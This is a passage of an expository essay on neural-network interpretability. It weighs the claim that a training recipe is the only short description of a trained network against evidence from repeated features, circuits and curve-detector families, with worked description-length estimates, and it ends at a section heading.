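# Reused features and circuit motifs as evidence that trained networks are compressible

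## The claim that only the training recipe is a short description

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a program sets by training the network on examples. Anyone who has the file for a trained network can read every weight, but reading them does not reveal how the network recognises objects in photographs or writes fluent text. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, look for smaller parts that they can describe in words. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge at a particular angle. A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that carries out some computation. Some of these parts repeat, and a motif is an abstract pattern that recurs in many places, in one network or across several.

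A trained network is compressible if a description much shorter than its weights could capture it. Repeated parts could shorten the description, because someone who finds the same part in a hundred places can describe it once and list the places. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording (2019) argued in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that the only short description of a trained network that people can understand is its training recipe, which consists of the objective, the learning rule and the architecture. If they are right, repeated parts shorten the description only a little, and defenders of the claim can add that networks trained with the same recipe would share parts anyway.

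### What a network consists of

The basic unit is the neuron. In the account that Stein and Raidl (2026) give in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, a neuron takes numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function σ to the sum:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

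A common choice of σ replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output a is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. If two neighbouring layers have 1,000 neurons each, and every neuron in the first connects to every neuron in the second, there are a million weights between them.

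The architecture fixes the number of neurons, their arrangement and the activation function, but not the weights. The objective is to minimize a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The learning rule is usually a form of gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly changes each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the training data.

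Networks for images are often convolutional. A filter in such a network is a small grid of weights, perhaps three pixels by three, that responds to one local pattern. Lindsay (2020) points out in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* that exactly the same filter weights apply at each location in the image. The resulting grid of activations, called a channel, records where the pattern occurs. A layer has many filters and so produces many channels. A filter in the next layer covers a small patch of all those channels at once, so a three-by-three filter over 64 channels has 576 weights. The designer builds the repetition of weights across locations into the architecture, which specifies it once for the whole image.

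Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Every layer reads these lists and adds to their values, so each list is a running total, called the residual stream. Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks do the adding. An attention head moves information between tokens. At each token, it scores the earlier tokens for relevance, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted average of the information those tokens hold. An MLP block works on each token separately and consists of neurons like the one in the formula above.

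### From a complicated world to an incompressible network

Lillicrap and Kording start from the premise that understanding requires a description compact enough for a person to take in. A full printout of the weights is exact but too long for that.

The recipe meets it, since by their count fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. A short program may call on a large library, but the recipe can be short without one. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released microgpt, a program of about 200 lines that trains and runs a small language model. As Julio notes in *Demystifying AI*, it imports only Python's basic modules for mathematics, random numbers and the operating system. A complete chat system takes more code. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, gives around 8,000 lines for Karpathy's version, including the training code and a web interface.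 That version does use a large library, but one person can still read its 8,000 lines.

Reading the code is easier than understanding what happens when it runs. Stein and Raidl argue that learning is opaque even to designers with full access to the process. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each update depends on the results of earlier ones, and the outcome varies with the training data. Researchers still struggle to explain some of the effects, such as grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples begins, much later, to handle new ones correctly. This weakens the recipe claim, because someone who has read the 200 lines knows how to make the network but may be unable to say anything about the resulting network.

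The trained weights are even harder to describe briefly. An object-recognition network has millions of them, and Lillicrap and Kording argue that these weights hold knowledge about many types of object across many visual scenes. Because the visual world is complicated, they conclude that this knowledge can't be compressed into anything a person could grasp, which leaves the recipe as the only short description. They suspect that the brain's rules of development and learning may likewise be far easier to understand than the tuning and connections they produce, and they recommend that neuroscientists study those rules more.

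The argument depends on inferring that a network is incompressible because it is complicated. Lindsay, a neuroscientist, grants that labels such as "face detector" for single neurons summarize a convolutional network poorly, but thinks that shorter descriptions exist. Only certain sets of weights make a network perform well, and those sets may share properties that can be stated. Lindsay cites two findings in support: networks that work as well with a fraction of their weights, and a study in which researchers could predict as many as 95% of a model's weights from the other 5%. Both findings show redundancy but don't explain the network, because 5% of several million weights is still too much for a person to take in.

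In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott revived the incompressibility argument for much larger models. They observe that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that fits in human short-term memory could be only about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could explain the model, the model itself could probably be orders of magnitude smaller. This is a good argument against a paragraph-length explanation, but a terabyte is a billion kilobytes, and a description the length of a textbook or a library shelf would fall in between. They also argue that compression keeps the core features but loses the long tail of edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where many of the risks lie. This second argument applies to the longer descriptions as well.

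### Tic-tac-toe and Go

Lillicrap and Kording make a similar point with two board games. Three rules, like "complete a line of three when possible" or "block the opponent's line", are enough to describe good play at tic-tac-toe. Someone who knows the rules understands a network that plays well, because there is little more to know about it.

Good play at Go has been described as following a heavy tail of rules. A few rules apply often and a great many apply rarely, but the rare ones together account for a large part of good play, so any small set of rules leaves out much of it. Suppose, for illustration, that good play draws on a million rules, and that the second most useful rule matters half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The top hundred rules then cover about 36% of the total and the top ten thousand about 68%, so even a list of ten thousand rules would omit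 nearly a third of what the network has learned.

Whether real networks have tails of rare rules like this is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by task. Even a network with such a tail might have a shorter description that keeps every rule. A million rare rules might be built from a small set of shared parts, as a million sentences share an alphabet, and the description could then state each part once. Isolated facts, such as a stranger's date of birth, can be shortened much less in this way.

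### Writing a network without training it

Lillicrap and Kording hedge their claim of incompressibility with the words "for the moment", and they allow that there might one day be an "intermediate language" in which people could write a strong network directly, without training. This concession can serve as a test for later evidence, in which someone builds a network from a description of how to do the task and measures how well it performs. Anything important that the description leaves out will lower performance, so a plausible story about a few neurons would not pass. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton used the same reasoning in a 2018 interview that Hendrycks and Hiscott quote, saying that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved that problem ages ago.

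The first languages of this kind handled tasks that people already knew how to solve. *Spec2Weights* (2026) traces this work back to Towell and Shavlik, who in 1994 compiled rules into a network's starting weights and then trained the network. RASP, from 2021, is a programming language for describing what transformers compute, and Tracr, a 2023 compiler, turns RASP programs into working transformer weights. In *Spec2Weights*, a language model reads a specification in plain English and writes a Python program that builds the weights, without using a special language.

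In 2026 Takehi and colleagues at MIT applied the method to games that people normally train networks to play. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication study, summarises the original experiments. The MIT group gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra the rules and source code of three simplified Atari games, with no data and no trial runs. The networks Astra wrote beat networks trained for 100 million steps with PPO, a standard trial-and-error method. Astra also wrote a network for Go with 243 inputs, six layers of 512 neurons and 82 outputs, or about 1.5 million weights. It wrote this network without any test runs, and the network beat two small PPO networks. When Astra could use 50 runs to improve its design, the result beat a PPO network of equal size that had trained on 20 million games.

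These networks have short descriptions because the language models that wrote them started from short descriptions. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that the models appear to devise a rule-based strategy first and then translate it into a sparse network whose neurons act as on/off switches. In Astra's network for the game Breakout, the first layer computes where the ball will land relative to the paddle, and the second moves the paddle there.

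That is only a partial pass. A language model did the writing, whereas Lillicrap and Kording had people in mind. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) used a 9×9 Go board, and beating small PPO networks on it is far from expert play, so the heavy tail may have hardly mattered. The games also have exact rules, and results are much weaker for photographs and scans, which do not. In *Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging* (2026), two language models wrote networks for six sets of small medical images. These networks did better than chance on every set, but worse than the same network after training on 256 labelled examples. The recipe claim predicts this pattern, since a few hundred images carried useful knowledge that the language models had not managed to put into the weights.

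Successfully writing a network shows that the task has a short solution at that level of skill, but a trained network may solve the task in some other way that nobody can state. Reading or repairing trained weights gives more direct evidence. Takehi and colleagues showed Astra a network that drove a simulated car into a ramp and stalled. Astra changed 3.5% of its 171,664 weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Astra also identified, from the weights alone, the game that each of four trained networks played. But *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* cites Ahmed (2026), who found that such readings rely more on local arithmetic and guesses about the dataset than on tracing the computation. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) also cites a finding by Liu and Yang that Astra, without tools, reads networks of 353 weights reliably but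 does worse at 3,457.

### The data that the recipe leaves out

One objection to calling the recipe a short description is that its 100 lines of code produce an object recogniser only when combined with the images, which the code refers to but doesn't contain. The same code would produce a different network if it were given X-rays instead of holiday photographs. Lindsay calls the dataset "undeniably non-compact" and asks whether an account of vision must include all of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, or whether a set of summary statistics could replace it.

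Lillicrap and Kording answer by splitting the description in two. One part is a set of compact principles that people can understand: the objective, the learning rule and the architecture. The other is the data, which do not compress and which nobody should expect to understand in the same way. This answer is reasonable, but it narrows the claim, because the principles alone describe every network the recipe could produce from any data and give little information about any particular trained network. If a description by recipe can leave out its incompressible part, then in fairness a description by repeated parts can too, provided that the amount left out is stated.

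Information theory can put numbers on the two parts. Imagine a sender and a receiver who start with the same untrained network and the same recipe. The sender transmits the training data batch by batch, using the network's own predictions to shorten each message, and both sides train on every batch once it has arrived. At the end the receiver has the data and an identical trained network. If Pₜ is the network at step t and Xₜ the batch, the total cost in bits is

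L = Σₜ log₂ (1 / Pₜ(Xₜ))

This scheme is prequential coding. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) leave out the bits needed to specify the architecture, the training algorithm and the random starting weights, because they add only a small constant to the total, and nearly all the rest goes to encoding the data.

Much of that code length records information that the network doesn't retain, including accidental details of the training text, such as which of two equally good words an author chose. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids encoding most of this information. The network being coded, called the student, generates candidate training examples, and a teacher network trained on real data selects among them. The message records only the selections. Each selection takes roughly as many bits as the divergence of the teacher's predictions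 from the student's, so it takes almost none where the two agree. For language models whose size and amount of training data are balanced for the available compute, the total is about one bit per weight, compared with the 16 or 32 bits developers usually use to store a weight during training.

The data that a network needs are far more compressible than the raw text, and the number of weights is a poor guide to how much there is to describe. Qiu and colleagues found that, at equal performance, larger models compress to smaller sizes, which weakens the inference from terabytes of weights to terabytes of knowledge. But one bit per weight still means about 125 megabytes for a model with a billion weights, in a code that no person could read. A better code might be shorter, but this one leaves the learned part far longer than the 100 lines of the recipe.

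The data problem does not arise for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are both easy to state, and together they determine the result, so the recipe is a complete short description, even for the game that Lillicrap and Kording chose as their hard example. Yet Finzi and colleagues point out that running the recipe takes thousands of hours on specialised chips, and that the resulting weights hold megabytes of information about openings, tactics and strategy. They argue that, for anyone with limited computing power, knowing the algorithm is different from knowing the outcome of running it. A person can understand AlphaZero's whole recipe without knowing why the trained network prefers one move to another.

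## When repetition shortens a description, and what coverage means

A description built from repeated parts would be about the trained network itself, so it could include what the recipe leaves out. Its length depends on how closely the parts repeat and how much of the network they make up.

### Features, circuits, families and motifs

Most of the vocabulary for these parts comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. The paper defines a feature as a scalar function, which assigns one number to each input. In the networks it covers, features are directions, meaning weighted sums of the neurons in one layer, and often a direction is a single neuron. A feature is meaningful if it responds to a property that someone can put into words, such as a floppy ear. Some neurons fail this test, including one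 in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Early work on circuits defines a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between features in adjacent layers. Later work on transformers also treats larger components, such as attention heads, as nodes.

A family is a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as one curve at ten orientations. A motif is more abstract. One example from Olah and colleagues is "unioning over cases". InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate paths, then combines the two into a detector for dog heads facing either way. The same layout could detect quite different objects, so two instances of a motif may have no features in common.

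Universality is the hypothesis that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. A feature is universal if it reliably forms across them. Olah and colleagues presented this hypothesis as deliberately speculative.

They took the word "motif" from systems biology and cite a textbook by Uri Alon. Alon was also one of the biologists who, as Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network motifs*, defined motifs as patterns of connections that occur significantly more often in a real network than in randomised ones. A well-known example is the feed-forward loop, in which one protein controls a second and the two together switch on a gene. To test a pattern, researchers count it in the real network, then shuffle the connections many times, letting each node keep its number of incoming and outgoing connections, and count again:

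z = (observed count − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the count in the shuffled networks, and a z above about 2 suggests that the pattern is more common than expected by chance. Stone, Simberloff and Artzy-Randrup (2019), in *Network motifs and their origins*, trace the same test to ecology, where Stone used it from 1988 to look for pairs of species that avoid sharing islands.

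The neural-network sense of "motif" is not based on such a test. Olah and colleagues call a pattern a motif because they repeatedly saw it while studying circuits in InceptionV1 and other models.

### Library, uses and corrections

In a companion article, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, compare repeated features to an inlined function, a piece of code that a compiler has pasted in wherever the program needs it. They add that the copies in a neural network may be inexact, since one unit may have slightly different wiring or a small exception. A full description therefore has three components:

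total length = library + instructions for each use + corrections

The library contains each repeated part once. The instructions specify where each copy goes and how it connects to its surroundings, and the corrections list every difference between a copy and its template. The remainder consists of the weights that belong to no repeated part, and the description must either include them in full or leave them unexplained.

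Bloem and de Rooij (2017), in *Large-scale network motif analysis using compression*, built a working code of this kind for graphs. It stores a pattern once, replaces each instance in the graph with a single marked node, and records which node of the pattern each outside connection belonged to. Their program can often shorten the description by leaving some instances out, because an instance with many outside connections can take more bits to reconnect than it saves.

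Suppose a network contains 100 near-copies of a block of 1,000 weights. Writing out every copy takes 100,000 numbers. A shorter description uses one template of 1,000 numbers, plus ten numbers per copy to place it, which adds another 1,000. If 5,000 weights across the copies differ from the template, listing a value and a position for each adds 10,000 numbers. The total is 12,000 numbers, 88% fewer than writing out every copy.

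The saving shrinks as the copies become less alike, and it reaches zero at 49,000 corrections. If the network has 5 million weights, saving 88,000 numbers shortens the whole description by less than 2%, and even perfect copies would not raise that above 2%. Repeated blocks would have to make up about 57% of the weights to halve the whole description at the same rate of saving.

Gradient descent almost never produces two identical weights, so the figure of 5,000 corrections assumes that small differences don't matter. An exact description has to include them. If each weight takes 16 bits and each difference from the template fits into 4, the 100 blocks shrink from 1.6 million bits to 432,000, which is still a large saving, but smaller than when small differences are ignored. An approximate description requires choosing a tolerance. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis,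 Dooms and colleagues (2026) set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within it. The lengths of two descriptions can be compared only if both have the same limit.

An abstract motif shortens a network's description less than a close copy does. The library entry for "unioning over cases" gives a layout but no weights, so the description of each use still has to include nearly all of its weights. The motif may help a person understand how the network is organized while barely shortening its description.

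The length of a description also depends on the size of the reused parts. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, tested this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite data or a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary. They trained many of these on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that reproduced the images with equal error. Small dictionaries held fragments of digits, and each image needed many of them. Very large dictionaries held nearly complete digits, so each image needed few entries, but identifying each entry took more bits. The shortest descriptions came from dictionaries of pen strokes, which many digits share.

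They also applied the count to one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. An existing dictionary of 25,000 features used about 65 entries to describe the layer's activations for each token. Naming an entry takes 14.6 bits and giving its strength takes 7, so each token takes 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for the layer's 768 activations at the same precision. The dictionary itself has 25,000 × 768 numbers, or about 134 million bits at 7 bits each, so the total saving exceeds the dictionary's size only after about 34,000 tokens. The count includes no bits for corrections, although the dictionary misses 7% of the variance. It also covers only the activations in one layer, not the weights that produce them.

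### Common patterns that save little

A pattern can be too common to be an accident and still barely shorten a network's description. Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2023), in *Compression-based inference of network motif sets*, extended Bloem and de Rooij's code to whole sets of motifs and applied it to connectomes, which are maps of the connections between neurons in a nervous system. One map covers a smell-processing region of the adult fruit fly, with 761 neurons and 36,901 connections. Motifs shorten its description by 61 bits. Under any fixed random model, the probability of saving k bits by chance is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which for 61 bits is less than one in two quintillion. But a plain list of the connections takes about 198,000 bits, so the motifs save only 0.03% of that length.

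The same map is 38% compressible overall. Nearly all the saving comes from two other regularities: some neurons have many more connections than others, and connections often run in both directions. Some researchers would call a two-way connection a motif of two neurons, which would give motifs a larger share. In the whole brain of a fruit fly larva, motifs of three to five neurons save 28,793 bits out of about 852,000, or 3.4%. Bénichou and colleagues found no motifs that shortened the description in 11 of the 24 connectomes.

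These maps show that a network can be compressible without motifs, and that proving a motif is real does not show that it covers much. However, the maps are of brains, not trained networks, and they leave out the strength of each connection.

### Repetition within a network and across networks

The invented network contained all 100 copies of the block. Suppose instead that 100 separately trained networks each contain one copy. Describing all 100 copies together still takes 12,000 numbers instead of 100,000. But someone with only one of the networks needs 1,110 numbers to describe the block's 1,000 weights, because the template takes 1,000, placement takes ten and corrections take 100.

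Recurrence across networks shortens their descriptions only by dividing the library's length among them. If the block appears 100 times in each of the 100 networks, sharing the template reduces each network's description from 12,000 numbers to 11,010. Repetition within each network had already produced almost all of the saving.

Universality mainly affects how much work interpretability research takes. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues imagine that, if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for those features in each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one at a time. So evidence for universality can show that interpretability findings will carry over to new models without showing that any one model is compressible.

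### Measures of coverage

Coverage is the share of a network that a set of repeated parts accounts for, and it depends on what one counts. Suppose each block in the invented network holds the incoming weights of one neuron. The network then has 5,000 neurons, and the family of 100 covers 2% of its neurons and 2% of its parameters. Both percentages count every neuron or parameter equally, although removing those 100 neurons might ruin the network's performance or make no difference.

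Researchers can also count only the parameters they understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights from small transformers and noted the inputs on which this changed the model's predictions. A language model then wrote a short description of those inputs, and the researchers tested it on new text. In transformers trained to have few non-zero weights, the descriptions passed for between 12 and 31% of the weights. This coverage comes from labeling each weight separately, and the labels would shorten a description only if many weights shared them.

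Other measures look at what passes through the network. If x is a layer's activity and x̂ is a reconstruction of it from the parts, then

explained variance = 1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

A reconstruction can score well by capturing large swings in activity that later layers ignore, while it misses small ones that decide the output.

Loss recovered is a more direct measure of the effect on the output. A language model's cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers replace a layer's activity with the reconstruction, let the rest of the model run, and measure the loss again. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses the formula

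loss recovered = (H₀ − H\*) / (H₀ − H)

where H is the original loss, H\* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss after ablation, here with the activity set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

The weakness of this measure is its baseline, because a model usually performs very badly when a whole layer's activity is set to zero. An invented model might have a loss of 2.0, which rises to 12.0 under ablation and to 2.2 with the reconstruction. The score is (12.0 − 2.2) / (12.0 − 2.0), or 98%. If each doubling of training compute lowers the loss by 0.1 at this level, a gap of 0.2 means that the altered model performs like one trained with a quarter of the compute. A model that guessed from word frequencies alone might have a loss of 7.0 and would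 still score 50%. With a gentler baseline, such as setting the activity to its average, the ablated loss might be 4.0, and the same reconstruction would score 90%.

The score also covers only one layer. If 30 layers each added 0.2 and the gaps summed, the loss would reach 8.0 and the score would drop to 40%. The gap is also an average over tokens. A rise of 0.2 could mean no change on 95% of tokens and a rise of 4 on the other 5%, which would divide the probability of the right token by about 55 on those tokens. We would expect this pattern if the parts captured common rules and missed rare ones.

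*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes a related score that compares all the model's predicted probabilities before and after the replacement. It can detect changes that don't affect the loss, but it uses the same zero baseline. Neither score shows that the parts are the network's own. *SAEBench* treats a good trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features as necessary but not sufficient. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries whose entries stayed close to their random starting values could match trained ones on these measures.

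Researchers usually evaluate circuits by measuring task performance under ablation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) calls a circuit a faithful explanation of a task if the model behaves the same way on that task after everything outside the circuit is ablated. Ablating only the circuit tests whether the model needs it. A circuit can pass both tests and still matter for only a tiny fraction of what the model does. Many methods also average over all the examples of a task before selecting a circuit, so they return a single circuit even if the model solves some examples in one way and the rest in another.

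Description length is the strictest measure because it includes the library and the corrections. By this measure, the invented network's description becomes 1.8% shorter. Researchers can apply it to activity, as Ayonrinde and colleagues did, or to the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and counts the bits needed to name the components that each input uses.

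### The argument from repeated parts

The case against the recipe claim has four premises:

1. Parts recur in trained networks.
2. Stating each part once shortens the description, even after counting the instructions and corrections.
3. The repeated parts cover much of what the network does.
4. The resulting description is about the trained network, and not merely about its making.

If all four are true, a trained network has a short description other than its recipe. That description refutes Lillicrap and Kording only if people can also understand it, and shortness doesn't guarantee that. Gauderis and colleagues count separately what it takes to relate the parts to human concepts, and note that a change which shortens a description can make its parts harder to interpret. They conjecture that what a network does well will mostly turn out to be understandable. Ayonrinde and colleagues also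 require that people can understand each feature on its own. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, and nobody could check them all for interactions.

Examples of recurring parts support only the first premise, which doesn't guarantee much compression. In the fruit fly's smell region, for example, the motifs are real but barely shorten the description. The premise about coverage is the hardest to establish, because a network can score high on one measure of coverage and low on another.

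The last premise requires a description to match the network's internal steps as well as its outputs. The game-playing networks written by language models need not meet this requirement. The description must also be specific. Suppose someone trains two networks with the same recipe and data but different random starting weights. "Networks trained this way contain curve detectors" may be true of both, and a defender of the recipe claim can accept it as a fact about what the recipe produces. A description that gives the template, the position of each copy and its exceptions would differ between the two networks. The shared recipe could explain why both have curve detectors, but someone would still have to work out these details for each network.

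## Curve detectors and their rotated copies in vision networks

Curve detectors are probably the best-understood neurons in InceptionV1, the photograph classifier studied in *Zoom In*. Its fifth layer, mixed3b, has ten of them, and each detects the same kind of curve at a different angle. Repeated parts should shorten the network's description here if they do so anywhere, because the copies are easy to recognise and researchers have traced the weights that produce them.

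### What the detectors respond to

Each detector responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Its activation is highest at one orientation and falls as the curve rotates away from it. The activation is somewhat higher when the two sides of the curve differ in colour, or when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, an effect that nobody has fully explained. The detectors formed while InceptionV1 was being trained to sort photographs into categories such as dog breeds, an objective that doesn't directly reward curve detection.

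Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four of them rest on the neurons' behaviour. Adjusting the pixels of random noise to raise a detector's activation produces a picture of a curve. The photographs that activate a detector most contain curves at the expected angle, and those that activate it moderately contain flatter or tilted ones. Drawn curves also activate the detectors across many backgrounds and degrees of curvature, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect. When researchers rotate a photograph that activates one detector, that detector's activation falls as the next one's rises. Together, the ten detectors cover the full circle of orientations, apart from a few gaps.

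The remaining arguments are based on the connections. The weights leading into a detector form a recognisable method for finding curves. The later neurons that use the detectors respond to shapes made of curves, such as circles and spirals. Someone who knows the method can also set the weights by hand to make neurons that behave much like the originals.

The evidence that these neurons detect curves is stronger for high activations than for low ones. OpenAI researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand for one of the ten detectors and found that the highest activations reliably came from curves. But the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and the labeller noticed no curve in many of the images that activated it weakly. Weighted by activation, clear and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. Some of the rest contained faint curves that the labeller had missed. The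 researchers also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" is therefore a good name for what the neuron mostly does, but an exact description of its behaviour would need many corrections.

### How earlier curves build later ones

The first layer of InceptionV1 consists largely of filters for short edges and colour contrasts. The next layers, up to mixed3a, combine edges into lines and small curves, and the curve detectors in mixed3b combine these into larger curves.

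A 5×5 grid of weights links each early curve detector to each later one, with one weight for every relative position. If the two detectors have similar orientations, the grid contains large positive weights in the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later detector therefore adds up the evidence for short arcs along a longer arc. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, so a curve that bends the other way lowers the later detector's activation.

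A later detector a quarter turn away has nearly the same weights, with two changes: the grids turn by 90 degrees, and each grid now belongs to the early detector a quarter turn further on. If T stands for rotating a feature together with its position, the rule is

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where W(a → b) is the weight from an early feature a to a later feature b. Olah and colleagues call this pattern equivariance, because rotating the image has the same effect as reassigning the activations among the detectors. Some researchers design networks that obey the rule exactly. InceptionV1's designers did not build it in, and training produced it approximately.

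### What one template saves

Suppose that ten early curve detectors feed the ten later ones, and that a grid of 25 weights connects each of the 100 pairs, for a total of 2,500 weights. The grids leading into one later detector contain 250 weights, and rotating them gives the grids for the other nine. Those 250 weights plus one angle for each later detector make 260 numbers, about 90% fewer than 2,500.

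If a fifth of the weights need correcting and each correction takes two numbers, the description grows to 1,260 numbers and the saving drops to about half. At 1,120 corrections, or 45% of the weights, there is no saving.

Some corrections are unavoidable because ten evenly spaced detectors are 36 degrees apart, but a 5×5 grid fits exactly onto itself only when turned by a multiple of 90 degrees. Rotating by any other angle means estimating each weight from its neighbours. Olah and colleagues illustrate the circuit with four detectors exactly 90 degrees apart, which they picked for their clean weights and even spacing, so their diagrams show the family at its most regular.

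The 2,500 weights are also a small part of the detectors' input weights. The previous layer has 256 channels, so a detector connected to all of them by 5×5 grids has 6,400 weights. Ten early curve detectors account for 250 of these, or 4%. The line detectors account for more. Olah and colleagues describe the rest as a long tail of smaller connections to other features, and say they don't understand the role of many of these weights.

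InceptionV1 also does not store the 5×5 grids in this form. It first combines the incoming channels into a smaller number and then applies 5×5 filters to the result. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights of the two steps together and ignore the activation function between them. The template therefore shortens the description of an approximation to the computation, and a program compressing the weight file could not use it directly.

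Whether a description can leave out a feature's many weak connections depends on the feature. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) ranked the kernels in several image classifiers by their estimated effect on a chosen feature. Kernels are the small grids of weights that link one channel to another. They deleted the lowest-ranked kernels without retraining and compared the feature's responses to 2,000 photographs before and after. One filter in the third layer of AlexNet, an older classifier, depends on 12,864 kernels, but keeping only 13 of them produced responses highly correlated with the originals. Other features deteriorated quickly as kernels were deleted. Individual responses can still be wrong when the correlation is high, so even the 13 kernels only approximate the original feature.

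### Copies by angle, size, colour and reflection

A less obvious family of neurons contains even closer copies. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and smoothness on the other, as where a sharply focused bird meets a blurred background. All fifteen take their strongest inputs from the same two groups of neurons, one for fine texture and one for coarse. Each detector uses one group on each side of a boundary, and only the angle of the boundary varies from one detector to the next.

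If each detector reads the 192 channels of the previous layer through 3×3 grids, the fifteen detectors have 25,920 weights between them. Two lists of 192 numbers define the groups, and two 3×3 grids per detector position them, so 654 numbers could replace all the weights. Most of this reduction comes from the shared inputs, and using rotated copies of a single pair of grids would reduce the count a little further. The real reduction is smaller, because the two groups reproduce the weights only approximately. Schubert and colleagues also found exceptions, including an input neuron that detects contrasts in texture but contributes as though it detected fine texture in general.

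Other families vary in size or colour. InceptionV1 has small circle detectors in early layers and large ones in later layers, and Olah and colleagues found that the same arrangement of weights builds circles from curves at several sizes. Some neurons respond to one hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it, with versions for different hues. Neurons that detect a contrast between two colours vary in both hue and angle. Swapping the two hues has the same effect as rotating the neuron by 180 degrees, so a description needs only half of the combinations of hue and angle. Other families vary more loosely, such as detectors for dog heads with long or short snouts, and no simple operation on the image turns one copy into another.

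Olah and colleagues compare this repetition to one function pasted throughout a program. The comparison fits the rotated families best, since the angle works like the function's argument. It fits the dog-head detectors, the earlier example of unioning over cases, less well. Their left-facing and right-facing paths run through three layers and inhibit each other at each step. The weights of one path are roughly the mirror image of the other's, so a description could include one path and a rule for reflecting it. But Olah and colleagues note that detectors for eyes, fur and other parts also connect to the final head detectors by more direct routes, which the description would have to include separately.

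Defenders of the recipe claim can point out that convolution already removes one kind of repetition from the weights. Without it, a network learns the same edge filters repeatedly at different positions in the image. A designer could build in rotated copies just as convolution builds in shifted ones. Olah and colleagues tried this by training a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half of the neurons had 16 exact rotated copies and the rest were constrained to be invariant to rotation. As they had predicted, it developed its own curve, boundary and fur detectors. Its accuracy was very poor, which they attributed to a lack of tuning, so the experiment does not show whether exact copies could replace the inexact ones without reducing accuracy.

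However, InceptionV1's architecture and training procedure contain no rule about rotation. The rotated copies reflect the training images, where edges and curves occur at every angle. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that high-low frequency detectors might not form on an artificial dataset.

### A curve detector written by hand

Curve detection also passes, on a small scale, the intermediate-language test, in which someone builds a working network from a description. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used what they had learned about how InceptionV1 detects curves to set the weights of an artificial curve-detecting network by hand, around 50,000 of them. Its neurons responded similarly to InceptionV1's on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations.

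A person could not keep 50,000 separate weights in mind, but can produce them using a short method. Edges form lines and small curves, these form larger curves, and at every stage a detector has positive weights along the tangent of the shape it detects. Each stage consists of rotated copies, so a person can work out one case and generate the others. A labelled list of neurons would not provide enough understanding to produce the weights.

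The hand-written detectors do not fully match InceptionV1's, which respond to curves of many colours and textures and are more robust to variation in both. Some of the small weights in the long tail may account for this difference, in which case the short description omits something useful. Matching responses to drawn curves is also a weaker test than replacing the original detectors in a network that classifies photographs.

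Curves are an easy subject for this kind of writing because geometry already has terms for arcs, tangents and angles, while there are no comparable terms for the difference between two breeds of terrier. And even a perfect template for a circuit of 50,000 weights would save less than 1% of InceptionV1's nearly seven million.

### Missing detectors and a continuous family

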